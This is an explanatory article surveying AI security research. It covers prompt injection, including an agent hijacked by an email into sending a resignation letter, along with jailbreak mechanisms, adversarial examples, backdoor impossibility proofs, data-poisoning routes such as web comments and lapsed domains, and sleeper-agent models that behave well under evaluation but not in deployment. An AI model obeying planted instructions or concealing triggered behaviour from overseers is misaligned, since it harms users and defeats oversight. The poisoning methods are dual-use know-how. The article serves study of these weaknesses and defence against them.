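# Security weaknesses of advanced AI systems and how researchers demonstrate them

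## What counts as a security weakness in an AI system

A security weakness in an AI system is a property that lets someone make the system act against the wishes of its developers or users, or take something from it that they meant to protect. Most of the research concerns large language models, programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. These models power chatbots, search tools, coding assistants and agents, which act through tools such as a browser, an email account or a code editor. AI systems inherit the security weaknesses of ordinary software. They also have weaknesses of their own, because a model learns its behavior through training instead of following rules written by a programmer. The study of these weaknesses is called adversarial machine learning.

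*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) gives a simple example involving the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser. A user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While doing the task, the agent opens an email from an outsider that instructs it to send the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. The agent sends the letter and never writes the reply. A model that OpenAI had trained to search for such failures found this attack in testing.

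The attacker in this case only has to send an email, without needing a password or a flaw in the browser's code. The agent reads the email and acts on it, as it does with other text, even though the sender has no authority to instruct it.

### How a model turns text into output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, which the model uses to look up a list of numbers called the token's embedding. The embeddings form a table with V rows and d columns, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and d is the length of each embedding. Further layers of arithmetic mix the embeddings so that the numbers at each position reflect the surrounding text. The model then scores every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation.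 The learned numbers in the table and the layers are the model's weights, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model.

Training sets a model's weights in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. Developers then train it on example answers and on human judgements of which answers are better, which teaches it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Refusal training is one kind of safeguard, a measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Another is a filter that checks the model's inputs or outputs. Developers often layer several safeguards.

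A learned refusal is hard to repair the way programmers repair code, by reading and changing a faulty line and checking what depends on it, because the weights contain no list of forbidden requests that anyone could correct. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the reference taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that organisations may be unable to audit weights for vulnerabilities as they often can with open-source software. The usual repair is more training. OpenAI trained the Atlas agent on the attacks that its automated attacker had found and sent the new version to all users. Such training changes how a model tends to respond to a range of inputs that nobody can list, and only further testing shows how wide that range is. OpenAI expects that prompt injection, the class of attack in the resignation case, is "unlikely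 to ever be fully 'solved'".

Some cryptographic algorithms have been proven secure under stated conditions. But as Vassilev and colleagues point out, the widely used machine-learning algorithms have no such proofs, so developers adopt defences because they appear to work, and a new attack can show that they don't.

### Refusals that do not reach far enough

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards forbid. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), the most influential account of why jailbreaks work, proposes two mechanisms. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a single model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a request can make these aims conflict, so that refusing would go against behaviour that the rest of training strongly rewards. The second is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining includes far more kinds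 of text than safety training does, so the model acquires abilities that no refusal example covers. When a harmful request arrives in a form that safety training did not cover, the model can still understand it but does not refuse.

Wei and colleagues tested this account by designing attacks based on the two ideas and trying them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, then among the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They used 32 harmful requests from the developers' own red-teaming (authorised testing in which people or programs act as attackers) and 317 requests they had not looked at while designing the attacks. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the requests, and on all 32 from the red-teaming sets, which past safety work was meant to cover.

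In those figures, an attack counted as successful if the model gave an on-topic answer, whether or not it was accurate, so the percentages measure how often refusals failed and are much weaker evidence of danger. An attack can also work for reasons other than the ones its designers had in mind, so the controls are better evidence for the mechanism. In one control, the researchers reversed the feature that was supposed to create the conflict between objectives, and GPT-4 then gave no forbidden answer to any request in the set.

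Wei and colleagues also argued that making models larger would not solve the problem. Competing objectives result from what developers train models to do, whatever their size. Mismatched generalisation may even get worse, because a more capable model understands more forms of request that safety training has to cover. They concluded that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

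This is still a hypothesis, though a well-supported one. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the specific reasons for these failures "insufficiently understood" and treats the two mechanisms as the prominent explanation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) repeats the coverage argument almost unchanged, saying that safety training uses relatively little data and tends to overfit to the patterns in it.

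Models have changed since 2023. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), who surveyed the literature up to August 2026 in *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, report that current models resist plainly harmful requests much better than earlier ones did, but that this does not make them robust against someone who works at getting around a refusal. Their own experiments used two small models, with about four and eight billion weights, so they cannot establish whether the same is true of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Still, the distinction matters for reading any safety claim, because a high refusal rate on ordinary harmful requests does not show that a model can resist attack.

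### One stream for instructions and data

The Atlas agent lacked a reliable way to identify who had requested the resignation letter. Better refusals would not have helped the user, because a resignation letter is a legitimate request and the user might have made it on another day.

An application built on a language model usually combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and any emails, documents or web pages the task requires into one sequence of tokens. Developers can mark the parts with special tokens or describe them in words, but the model has to learn to respect those marks, and nothing guarantees that it will. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov et al., 2025) traces the problem to the embedding table. A word has the same row in the table whether it appears in an instruction or in a document, so its initial representation carries no information about its role, and the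 model must infer that role from context.

Older systems also confused data with commands. Old telephone networks carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tones could give the switch commands. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts how a new standard fixed this in the 1980s by moving the commands to a separate channel. Databases had a similar flaw, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing beforehand which part is command and which is data, so that no input can run as a command.

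In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the parameterised query, which prevents SQL injection, probably has no equivalent for language models. A database engine treats commands and data differently, and the parameterised query enforces that difference. A language model only predicts the next token. Training it to favour the developer's instructions, or highlighting the data for it, adds a distinction that the underlying mechanism lacks. David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security jargon, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf, when the outsider has no such privileges. On this view, the designer should assume that the model will sometimes be fooled and limit what it can do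 when that happens.

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and at first people assumed the attacker was the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) were the first to describe the indirect form, in which an attacker never interacts with the model but leaves instructions in material it is likely to retrieve. They demonstrated this on test applications they had built on GPT-4 and on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, where text on a web page could steer the chatbot even when the user could not see that text. They also warned that an assistant that reads and sends email could pass the planted instructions on to other people's assistants, like a computer worm. Their demonstrations were worked examples without success rates, so they show that the attack is possible but not how often it would succeed.

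If the missing boundary is a cause, supplying one should make fewer attacks succeed, and Zverev and colleagues tested this. They left the embeddings of instruction tokens unchanged and applied a fixed rotation to those of data tokens, splitting each embedding's list of numbers into pairs and turning every pair by 90 degrees. A word in a document then starts out with a different representation from the same word in an instruction. They fine-tuned several models of roughly 7 to 13 billion weights on ordinary instruction-following examples containing no attacks, so any gain in security should come from the change in design. Averaged across models, the attack success rate (the share of attack attempts that succeed by a study's own scoring rule) fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark of planted instructions in text, and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another.

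These results support the diagnosis but also show its limits. The rotation marks which tokens are data, but the model still has to learn how to use that information, and it still followed more than a quarter of the injections in the harder of those two tests. The method also assumes that the application can identify in advance which text is data. That assumption holds for an email client, but less clearly for a general chatbot whose users mix requests with pasted documents.

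### Where an attacker can reach the system

Planting instructions in an email is one of several ways to attack an AI system. The table groups the main weaknesses by what the attacker acts on and lists the capability that Vassilev and colleagues associate with each.

| What the attacker touches | Main weaknesses | Capability in the NIST taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own input | Jailbreaks | Query access |
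| Material the model reads | Prompt injection | Resource control |
| Training data | Data poisoning, backdoors | Training data control |
| Outputs | Extraction | Query access |
| Weights | Removal of refusals, tampering with a model before others use it | Model control |
| Software and hardware around the model | Theft, intrusion, ordinary bugs | Mostly left to conventional cybersecurity |

Definitions of "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" vary. In the NIST taxonomy, a user who overrides the application developer's instructions also commits prompt injection, and the planted email counts as *indirect* prompt injection. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, separate the terms more clearly, by who attacks whom. In a jailbreak, the user works against the intentions of the model's developer. In prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material the model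 reads, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. The two can still occur together. Mia and colleagues treat an attack's route as separate from its objective, and count an injection as a jailbreak when it also gets past an explicit safety policy.

Data poisoning means placing material in training data so that the trained model misbehaves. This is possible because a large training set may consist of links to files on other people's servers, which no single organisation controls. Poisoning can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Backdoors are hard to test for because the model behaves normally on every input that lacks the trigger. Many companies build on models that someone else trained, and a supplier can also create a backdoor by tampering with the weights directly.

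In extraction, an attacker uses a model's outputs to recover its training data or properties of the model itself. Models memorise some of their training data, which can include personal details. Information about the model's internals may be valuable in itself and may also make later attacks easier.

An attacker who has a model's weights has the most freedom. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, which can remove its refusals. If the developer keeps the weights private, an attacker would have to get past conventional security to steal them. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the surrounding platform to the older cybersecurity taxonomies. The boundary is not always clear, though, and their survey includes work in which researchers recovered simple neural networks from the electromagnetic emissions of the hardware that ran them.

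The taxonomy also sorts attacks by purpose. An attacker may want to make a system unavailable to others (availability), make it work towards the attacker's ends (integrity), obtain restricted information (privacy), or get past restrictions on harmful use (misuse), a category the taxonomy adds for generative AI. Attacks that use the same route can have different purposes. The resignation letter was an attack on integrity through the user's inbox. In another scenario OpenAI describes, an email in the same inbox makes the agent forward the user's tax documents, which would breach privacy.

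### What the attacker knows

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Two studies of the same defence can reach opposite results because they assume different attackers.

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. An attacker with full, or white-box, access has the weights, can see the model's internal numbers as it computes, and can calculate gradients, which show how a small change in the input would shift the output. An attacker with access to output scores can't see the internals but learns how the model rated every candidate token for each query. This helps considerably, because the attacker can tell from the scores when a failed attempt came close. An attacker with access to text alone sees only the finished answer, as an ordinary chatbot user does.

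Text-only access is the most common situation, and white-box access is the most demanding assumption. Keeping a model's weights secret does not fully protect it from attacks developed with white-box access, because some attacks transfer from one model to another. An attacker can develop an attack on an open-weight model, with full access, and then try it on a closed one.

Security researchers generally assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The idea goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Nasr and colleagues apply it to language models and also assume that the attacker has ample computing power, because an attack that fails for lack of knowledge or resources doesn't show that the defence is strong. Defences therefore need testing against adaptive attacks, which are designed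 or adjusted to defeat a particular defence. Such testing also makes practical sense because anyone who can query a system repeatedly can learn a good deal about its defences by trial and error.

Real attackers often know less than Kerckhoffs's principle assumes, and they have limited time and money. Vassilev and colleagues note that testing before release can still make an attack take more time or money than many would-be attackers will spend. Nobody should rely solely on a defence that fails under Kerckhoffs's assumption, but it may still stop most attackers.

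The Atlas case shows that finding an attack and using it require different things. OpenAI's automated attacker could try each candidate email in a simulator and then read the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to outside users. An outsider would have had to search with much less information. Once someone has found the attack, though, using it requires only the victim's email address.

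### Four questions about any weakness

Mathematical proofs can show whether a weakness is possible in principle. For example, a proof can show that every system of a certain kind must have a given flaw, or that no filter of a certain kind can catch every bad output. A proof applies only to systems that match its assumptions, and it may not show how hard the flaw is to exploit.

Laboratory experiments test whether the weakness appears in models that people actually train, and how strongly. Researchers can vary one thing at a time, as Zverev and colleagues did with their rotation, so experiments are the best source of evidence about causes. But they are less realistic, because the models are often small and the attacks may come from a fixed list.

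A product adds filters, permissions, confirmation steps and monitoring, any of which might stop an attack that works on the bare model. To find out, researchers have to test the product itself, as they did with Bing Chat in 2023 and as OpenAI did with its own browser agent. A successful attack shows that the model and its safeguards together failed at least once, on the version tested, which the vendor may have changed since.

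None of this shows that anyone is carrying out such attacks. OpenAI separates the attacks it discovers internally from those it observes "in the wild". Evidence of real attacks comes from incident reports, court files and companies that monitor for abuse. These sources cover only attacks that someone noticed, and a hijacked assistant may leave little trace beyond an ordinary-looking email sent from its user's own account.

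## What mathematical proofs show about these weaknesses

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Researchers first studied these inputs with image classifiers, where a change too faint for a person to notice could turn a correct label into a confident wrong one. Simple mathematics explains why this happens and why ordinary testing can miss the problem.

### Small changes that add up

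Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the weakness to linearity. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If an attacker may change each of n inputs by at most ε, the most damaging attack raises every input with a positive weight by ε and lowers every input with a negative weight by ε. The score then rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight.

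Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 10,000 inputs, about the number of pixels in a small image, and each weight is 0.01 in size. Changing every input by 0.01 in the worst direction moves the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and their total typically grows only with the square root of the number of inputs, so they move the score by about 100 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01. The attacker gets a hundred times the effect of random noise without changing any pixel by more, and this advantage grows with the number of pixels.

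The same gap appeared in neural networks. One network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial images of handwritten digits, in which each pixel was changed by up to a quarter of the range from white to black. A similar network trained on such images misclassified 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same size instead left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise.

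Researchers disagree about whether linearity is the real cause in deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks were unusually non-linear in the direction of adversarial examples, which contradicts the assumption behind the linearity explanation. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) reviews one rival explanation, that networks rely on features that predict the right label but that small changes can disturb. Under either explanation, a model's performance on random inputs is a poor guide to its performance on worst-case inputs.

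### Guarantees against small changes

Randomised smoothing, a method for image classifiers, adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a vote. If the winning label has a large enough lead, researchers can prove that no change to the image within a calculated distance will overturn the result, apart from a small chance of sampling error. This worst-case guarantee is called certified robustness.

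The method does not carry over directly to language. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that words are discrete, so adding a little noise to each one has no obvious equivalent, and that parts of the input, such as the application's own template, must stay constant. SmoothLLM, an early certified defence against jailbreaks, instead changes characters at random in several copies of the prompt and combines the responses. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once some number k of characters has changed.

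*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this assumption rarely holds, because attack success declined exponentially as more characters changed rather than dropping abruptly to zero. The paper instead assumes that an attack fails with at least a stated probability once enough characters have changed, and derives a probabilistic certificate from measurements on two known kinds of attack. The certificate is therefore reliable only to the extent that the next attack resembles those two. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) extends the theory to smoothing defences in general. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes that such defences often require more computation and make the model less useful. Certificates of this kind also cover only small edits to a given text, while someone writing a jailbreak can reword the whole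 request.

### Behaviour that training makes rare

Safety training usually makes a behaviour unlikely without removing it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that this leaves the model open to a long enough prompt. They describe the model as a mixture of two sources of text, an ill-behaved one with a small weight α and a well-behaved one with the remaining weight. A prompt changes the balance. Each sentence typical of the ill-behaved source multiplies that source's odds by roughly e^β, where β measures how different the two sources are. The theorem guarantees that a misaligning prompt exists with a length, in sentences, of

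(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4),

where ε is how close the model's average behaviour score then comes to the bad level set by the ill-behaved source.

The bound on prompt length depends on the logarithm of α, so making the behaviour much rarer raises the bound only a little. Suppose α is one in 485 million, so that log 1/α is 20, and β is 10. Both values lie within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's Llama models. Each sentence of the prompt then multiplies the odds of the ill-behaved source by about 22,000. Two sentences make the two sources equally likely, and a third makes the ill-behaved one about 22,000 times as likely as the other. Sampling 100 answers and keeping the best-behaved one would add less than half a sentence to the bound.

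Almost any model can be written as a mixture of this kind. The proof depends mainly on the assumption that the two sources stay distinguishable, by at least β per sentence, however long the prompt becomes. The ill-behaved source must also stay ill-behaved whatever the prompt. Nobody knows how to extract such sources from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used a copy of Llama 2 13B chat, which they had trained to behave badly, as a stand-in. Prompting the original model with text sampled from the copy made it behave badly within about three sentences, as the theory predicted.

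That is decent evidence for the mechanism in one model family. But the behaviours tested were disagreeableness and anti-immigration statements, and the guarantee covers only the next sentence, not a long and accurate answer to a dangerous request. The theorem also doesn't cover products that screen prompts before the model reads them. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could help in theory, but a limit of three sentences would make most products useless.

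### Backdoors that no efficient test finds

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack by the company that trains the model. In its example, a bank pays an outside firm to build a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making tiny changes to it, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested.

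Their first theorem applies to any classifier, provided the bank can only submit inputs and see the answers. The construction uses digital signatures, which are easy to produce with a secret key and infeasible to forge without it, so the bank cannot find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from an honest one. In the second theorem, the bank also has the weights and the training data, and still cannot tell the two classifiers apart. This stronger result covers only two simple designs, one built on random features and the other a network with a single hidden layer. The dishonest firm uses the proper training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers used in training.

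Both theorems assume that certain cryptographic problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows manageably with the size of the problem. Cryptographers widely accept such assumptions. The more important condition is that the attacker controls the training. Anyone who uses a closed model through its developer's service is in the same position as the bank in the first theorem. The second theorem does not extend to the much deeper networks behind language models, so it leaves open whether someone with a language model's weights could find such a backdoor.

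The result also limits certification. Even if a training method produced perfectly robust classifiers, a dishonest trainer could deliver one in which every input had an adversarial example, and no efficient test could distinguish it from a robust one. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore consider remedies that do not depend on detection. A client could verify that the training was done honestly, including the choice of random numbers, or apply smoothing, which works only if the client knows how large a change the backdoor uses.

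An outsider who can only poison the data has much less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who influence training only through the labels on examples, which is how researchers have installed most of their backdoors in language models. Training installs a hidden trigger rule by learning it from the labelled examples, so a defender with the weights and equally many labelled examples can recover the rule by running the same training. The attacker cannot use this method to install a rule that is too hard to learn. In experiments on four models of 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and prevented recovery of the rule.

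However, the proof assumes the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, and a defender who does not suspect a backdoor has none. Kaneko's result concerns how hard it is to reconstruct a trigger rule from such examples, and it does not make the backdoor any easier to notice.

### Filters weaker than the model

Many products screen prompts with a classifier that uses much less computation than the model behind it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models no such filter can work. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which let a sender lock a message quickly but take a set amount of computation to open, even with many processors. The attacker locks a harmful request in a puzzle and hides it in the random choices that go into writing an innocent-looking prompt. A filter without enough time to open the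 puzzle cannot detect the request, but the model has enough time to recover it and carry it out.

Products meet the assumption that the filter is faster than the model, since a filter that needed as much computation as the model would defeat much of its purpose. The other assumption, that the model is specially built to look for puzzles hidden in word choices and obey what it finds there, is much less realistic. Ball and colleagues concede that such behaviour may be contrived, but reply that flaws which first looked artificial have led to real losses. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a weakness in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain.

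Their broader conclusion, that external filters cannot make a model safe, is true in the sense that no filtering method works for every possible model. This does not mean that filters must fail for a particular model. However, a more ordinary gap between model and filter can arise when a capable model understands an encoding or a language that a small classifier does not, which is close to what Wei and colleagues called mismatched generalisation.

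A second theorem covers filters that check the model's answers, even filters with more computing time than the model. In this theorem, whether an answer is harmful depends on the solution to a puzzle that the filter cannot solve. The theorem applies when judging an answer is very hard, as it might be for a complex business plan with a hidden discriminatory effect. An output filter is easy to build when the harm is plain from the text.

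### Proofs about prompt injection

Two proofs from 2026 set limits on defences against prompt injection. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof about wrappers, which rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. No wrapper can do all three of the following: treat similar prompts similarly, leave every safe prompt unchanged, and make every output safe. For example, if each prompt is a point on a line, numbered by how dangerous it is, and only prompts below 5 are safe, the wrapper has to leave 4.9, 4.99 and 4.999 unchanged. If it also treats similar prompts similarly, it has to leave 5 unchanged, and 5 is not safe.

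A prompt exactly on the threshold is not a serious problem. A further theorem shows that a whole region of prompts stays unsafe, but only where danger rises steeply compared with what the rewriting can remove. The theorem doesn't cover filters that block some prompts outright, as many deployed filters do, because they treat two nearly identical prompts in completely different ways. Bhatt and colleagues also exclude safety training, output filters and changes to the model's architecture.

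*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) examines models that use a shared representation for instructions and data. It requires that a model's decisions to refuse, use a tool or write to memory depend on what an untrusted text means, never on how it is encoded. But the same meaning can be encoded in infinitely many ways, training covers only finitely many of them, and untrusted tokens enter the same calculations that produce the decisions. The paper concludes that perfect prevention is impossible within such a model.

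The argument supports only the weaker claim that correct behaviour on the training examples does not guarantee correct behaviour on every other form. It does not show that an attack will succeed. A model that refused every request would satisfy the paper's condition despite its shared embeddings. In the paper's small test, two open-weight models refused the harmful request under all five injection techniques, although the wording of some answers changed.

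Pant and colleagues exclude from their theorem designs that enforce a separation between instructions and data, and they count the rotated embeddings of Zverev and colleagues as an early example. But the rotation only made injections less likely to succeed, so a design can fall outside the theorem and still be insecure. Even perfect separation would leave some attacks possible. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data can do damage without being read as an instruction, for example when a false detail ends up in the input to a tool.

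*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) also gives a positive result, a computer-checked guarantee for agents that fix their plan before reading anything untrusted. If, when the first untrusted text arrives, the surrounding software permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call, the attacker can learn only what the planned task could have disclosed anyway. The proof lets the attacker choose which planted instructions the model obeys, but it assumes that each injection is a single tool call and that when the model obeys does not depend on secrets. The guarantee does not cover agents that choose every step as they go, or harmful actions that leak nothing, such as sending the resignation letter in the Atlas case.

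### Is prevention impossible "in the general case"?

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) states that preventing prompt injection is known to be "impossible in the general case". A commenter objected that the paper it links as support is about jailbreaks, and that other architectures seem possible.

Taken literally, the claim that every model is vulnerable to prompt injection is false. A model that never reads untrusted text is immune, and Dongol's theorem rules out one kind of harm for some agents that do read it. A defensible version is that no known training method guarantees that a model will never obey planted instructions when it processes them together with genuine ones, and Pant and colleagues give good reasons for that. None of these theorems shows that every useful model has an injection that works. Wolf and colleagues come closest,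 but their bound depends on the two sources staying distinguishable, and it grows in proportion to the length of any well-behaved text that comes before the attacker's.

An impossibility result also doesn't show how much effort an attack takes. Anyone could in principle break most of the encryption in daily use by trying every key, but people rely on it because nobody has enough computing power to do so. Wolf and colleagues bound the length of a prompt, but not the effort needed to find it without a badly behaved copy of the model to sample from.

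Measured attack success rates can therefore fall a long way without contradicting the proofs. The same Schneier on Security post reports that attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. Those scenarios are not a random sample of real attacks, and even if they were, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%.

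## Training experiments with poisoned data and removed safeguards

Researchers use experiments to find how many documents someone who can only post on the web would need to plant a backdoor, a number that the theorems about backdoors do not give. They train several models in the same way except for one change, such as adding a few hundred poisoned documents to the data, and compare how the models behave.

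To show that poisoned data caused a backdoor, a study needs two comparisons. The poisoned model should misbehave when the trigger is present and behave normally when it is absent, and a model trained without the poisoned data should ignore the trigger. Results also vary by chance, because the software randomly sets the starting weights and the order of the documents, so careful studies repeat each run several times. Each data point requires training a whole model, which is expensive, and researchers can usually afford this only for models much smaller than the ones companies sell.

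### How many documents a backdoor takes

Until 2025, researchers who studied poisoned pretraining data usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%. That assumption makes large models look safe, because developers train larger models on more text and the attacker would have to plant more of it. A common rule is to use about 20 training tokens for each weight. A model with 13 billion weights would then need about 260 billion tokens, and an attacker would have to plant 260 million of them to control 0.1%.

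Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the share of training data that is poisoned. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced AI) and the Alan Turing Institute (a British research institute) collaborated on the study. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Each model's data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. For the two smaller sizes, the team also trained versions on half and on twice the usual amount of text. It trained every combination three times.

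The backdoor was designed to be harmless, making the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Researchers can measure this straight after pretraining, whereas a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests often shows up only after further training. The team scored the output by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, which is low for coherent writing and very high for random tokens. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger, which meant the text was noticeably degraded.

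The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is about 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens and 0.0035% of the roughly 12 billion normally used to train the smallest. The attack worked about as well on the largest model as on the smallest, even though the poisoned share of its data was more than 20 times smaller.

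Larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution, but that can't be the whole explanation because doubling or halving the clean text made little difference to models of the same size. A plausible reason is that ordinary text never contains the trigger, so training on more of it does little to weaken the model's learned response to the trigger.

The same pattern appeared in smaller experiments. Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, even as their share of the data varied from 0.1% to 5%. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta, so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests it otherwise refused. Raising the number of clean examples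 from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success. The pattern therefore held for one harmful behaviour too, but this attack would require getting poisoned examples into the developer's own fine-tuning data, which is harder than publishing a web page.

The rule covers backdoors but not damage to a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on data with varying amounts of random corruption and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The loss of quality followed a power law, roughly C × ε^a, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a are fitted constants. If training responded smoothly to small amounts of poison, a would be 2, and a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The fitted exponents were not whole numbers, which Halder and colleagues tentatively attribute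 to rare examples carrying much of the information in text. Because the damage depends on the poisoned share, someone who wants to make a large model generally worse needs a great deal of poisoned text.

Anthropic found that the number of documents needed to poison a model is nearly constant across model sizes, but it limits this result to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the finding makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. Models learn to produce gibberish very easily, but a harder behaviour might need more documents, and it might not survive the training that turns a raw model into a product.

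### Getting documents into the training data

The 250 poisoned documents matter only if an attacker can get them past the people who assemble the training data. Carlini and colleagues argued in 2023 that this was practical, either by buying lapsed web domains that published datasets still listed or by editing Wikipedia. Souly and colleagues report that Carlini's team estimated an attacker might manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used open dataset. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, 0.27% is about 700 million tokens, more than 1,600 times what the 250 documents contained.

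That estimate depends heavily on how much of the data comes from Wikipedia. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) note that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a newer version. They instead studied the rest of the web, where an attacker could post text in public comment sections. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced the comments in stored copies of web pages with test text and ran the pages through the filters that produced Dolma 3.

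A poisoned web comment reaches the training data only if three conditions hold. The page must have comments, as 3.4% of about 182,000 sampled pages did. The comment must remain after software extracts the page's text, which happened 71.9% of the time. The page must then pass filters for length, language and quality, as 5.5% did. Multiplying these rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker would need to comment on roughly 190,000 pages to plant 250 poisoned documents. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible for someone with automated tools.

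The true figure could be higher or lower. Many sites block automated posting in ways that a stored page does not reveal, and the large AI companies use their own crawlers and filters. Graf and colleagues also tested online advertisements and found that they would not work, because the stored page does not include the advertisement's text. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. In the team's tests, rewriting removed gibberish-style poison like that in the 250-document study, but about two-thirds of planted false claims remained.

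### Whether a backdoor survives later training

A backdoor may survive the training stages that follow pretraining. The best-known evidence is "Sleeper Agents", by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who built models that produced harmful text in response to cues such as the year stated in the prompt. The behaviour persisted through safety training, as *SilentCall* (2026) recounts. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) explains that this kind of trigger is especially troubling because a date is ordinary text, so a model can behave well throughout its evaluation and change once people are using it.

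Hubinger and colleagues also found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models. But they trained the backdoors in after pretraining, using access that an outsider posting on the web doesn't have. Their result shows what safety training can remove, but leaves open whether an outsider could insert such a backdoor. Two studies from 2026 tracked the effects of poisoned pretraining data through to a finished model, with conflicting results.

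Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on data that included text favouring one company over a rival, then trained them on clean data to follow instructions. When poisoned text made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens, the largest model chose the favoured company 19.0 percentage points more often than a clean model. After instruction training, the difference fell to 2.6 points. It fell less in the smallest model, from 18.6 to 7.4 points.

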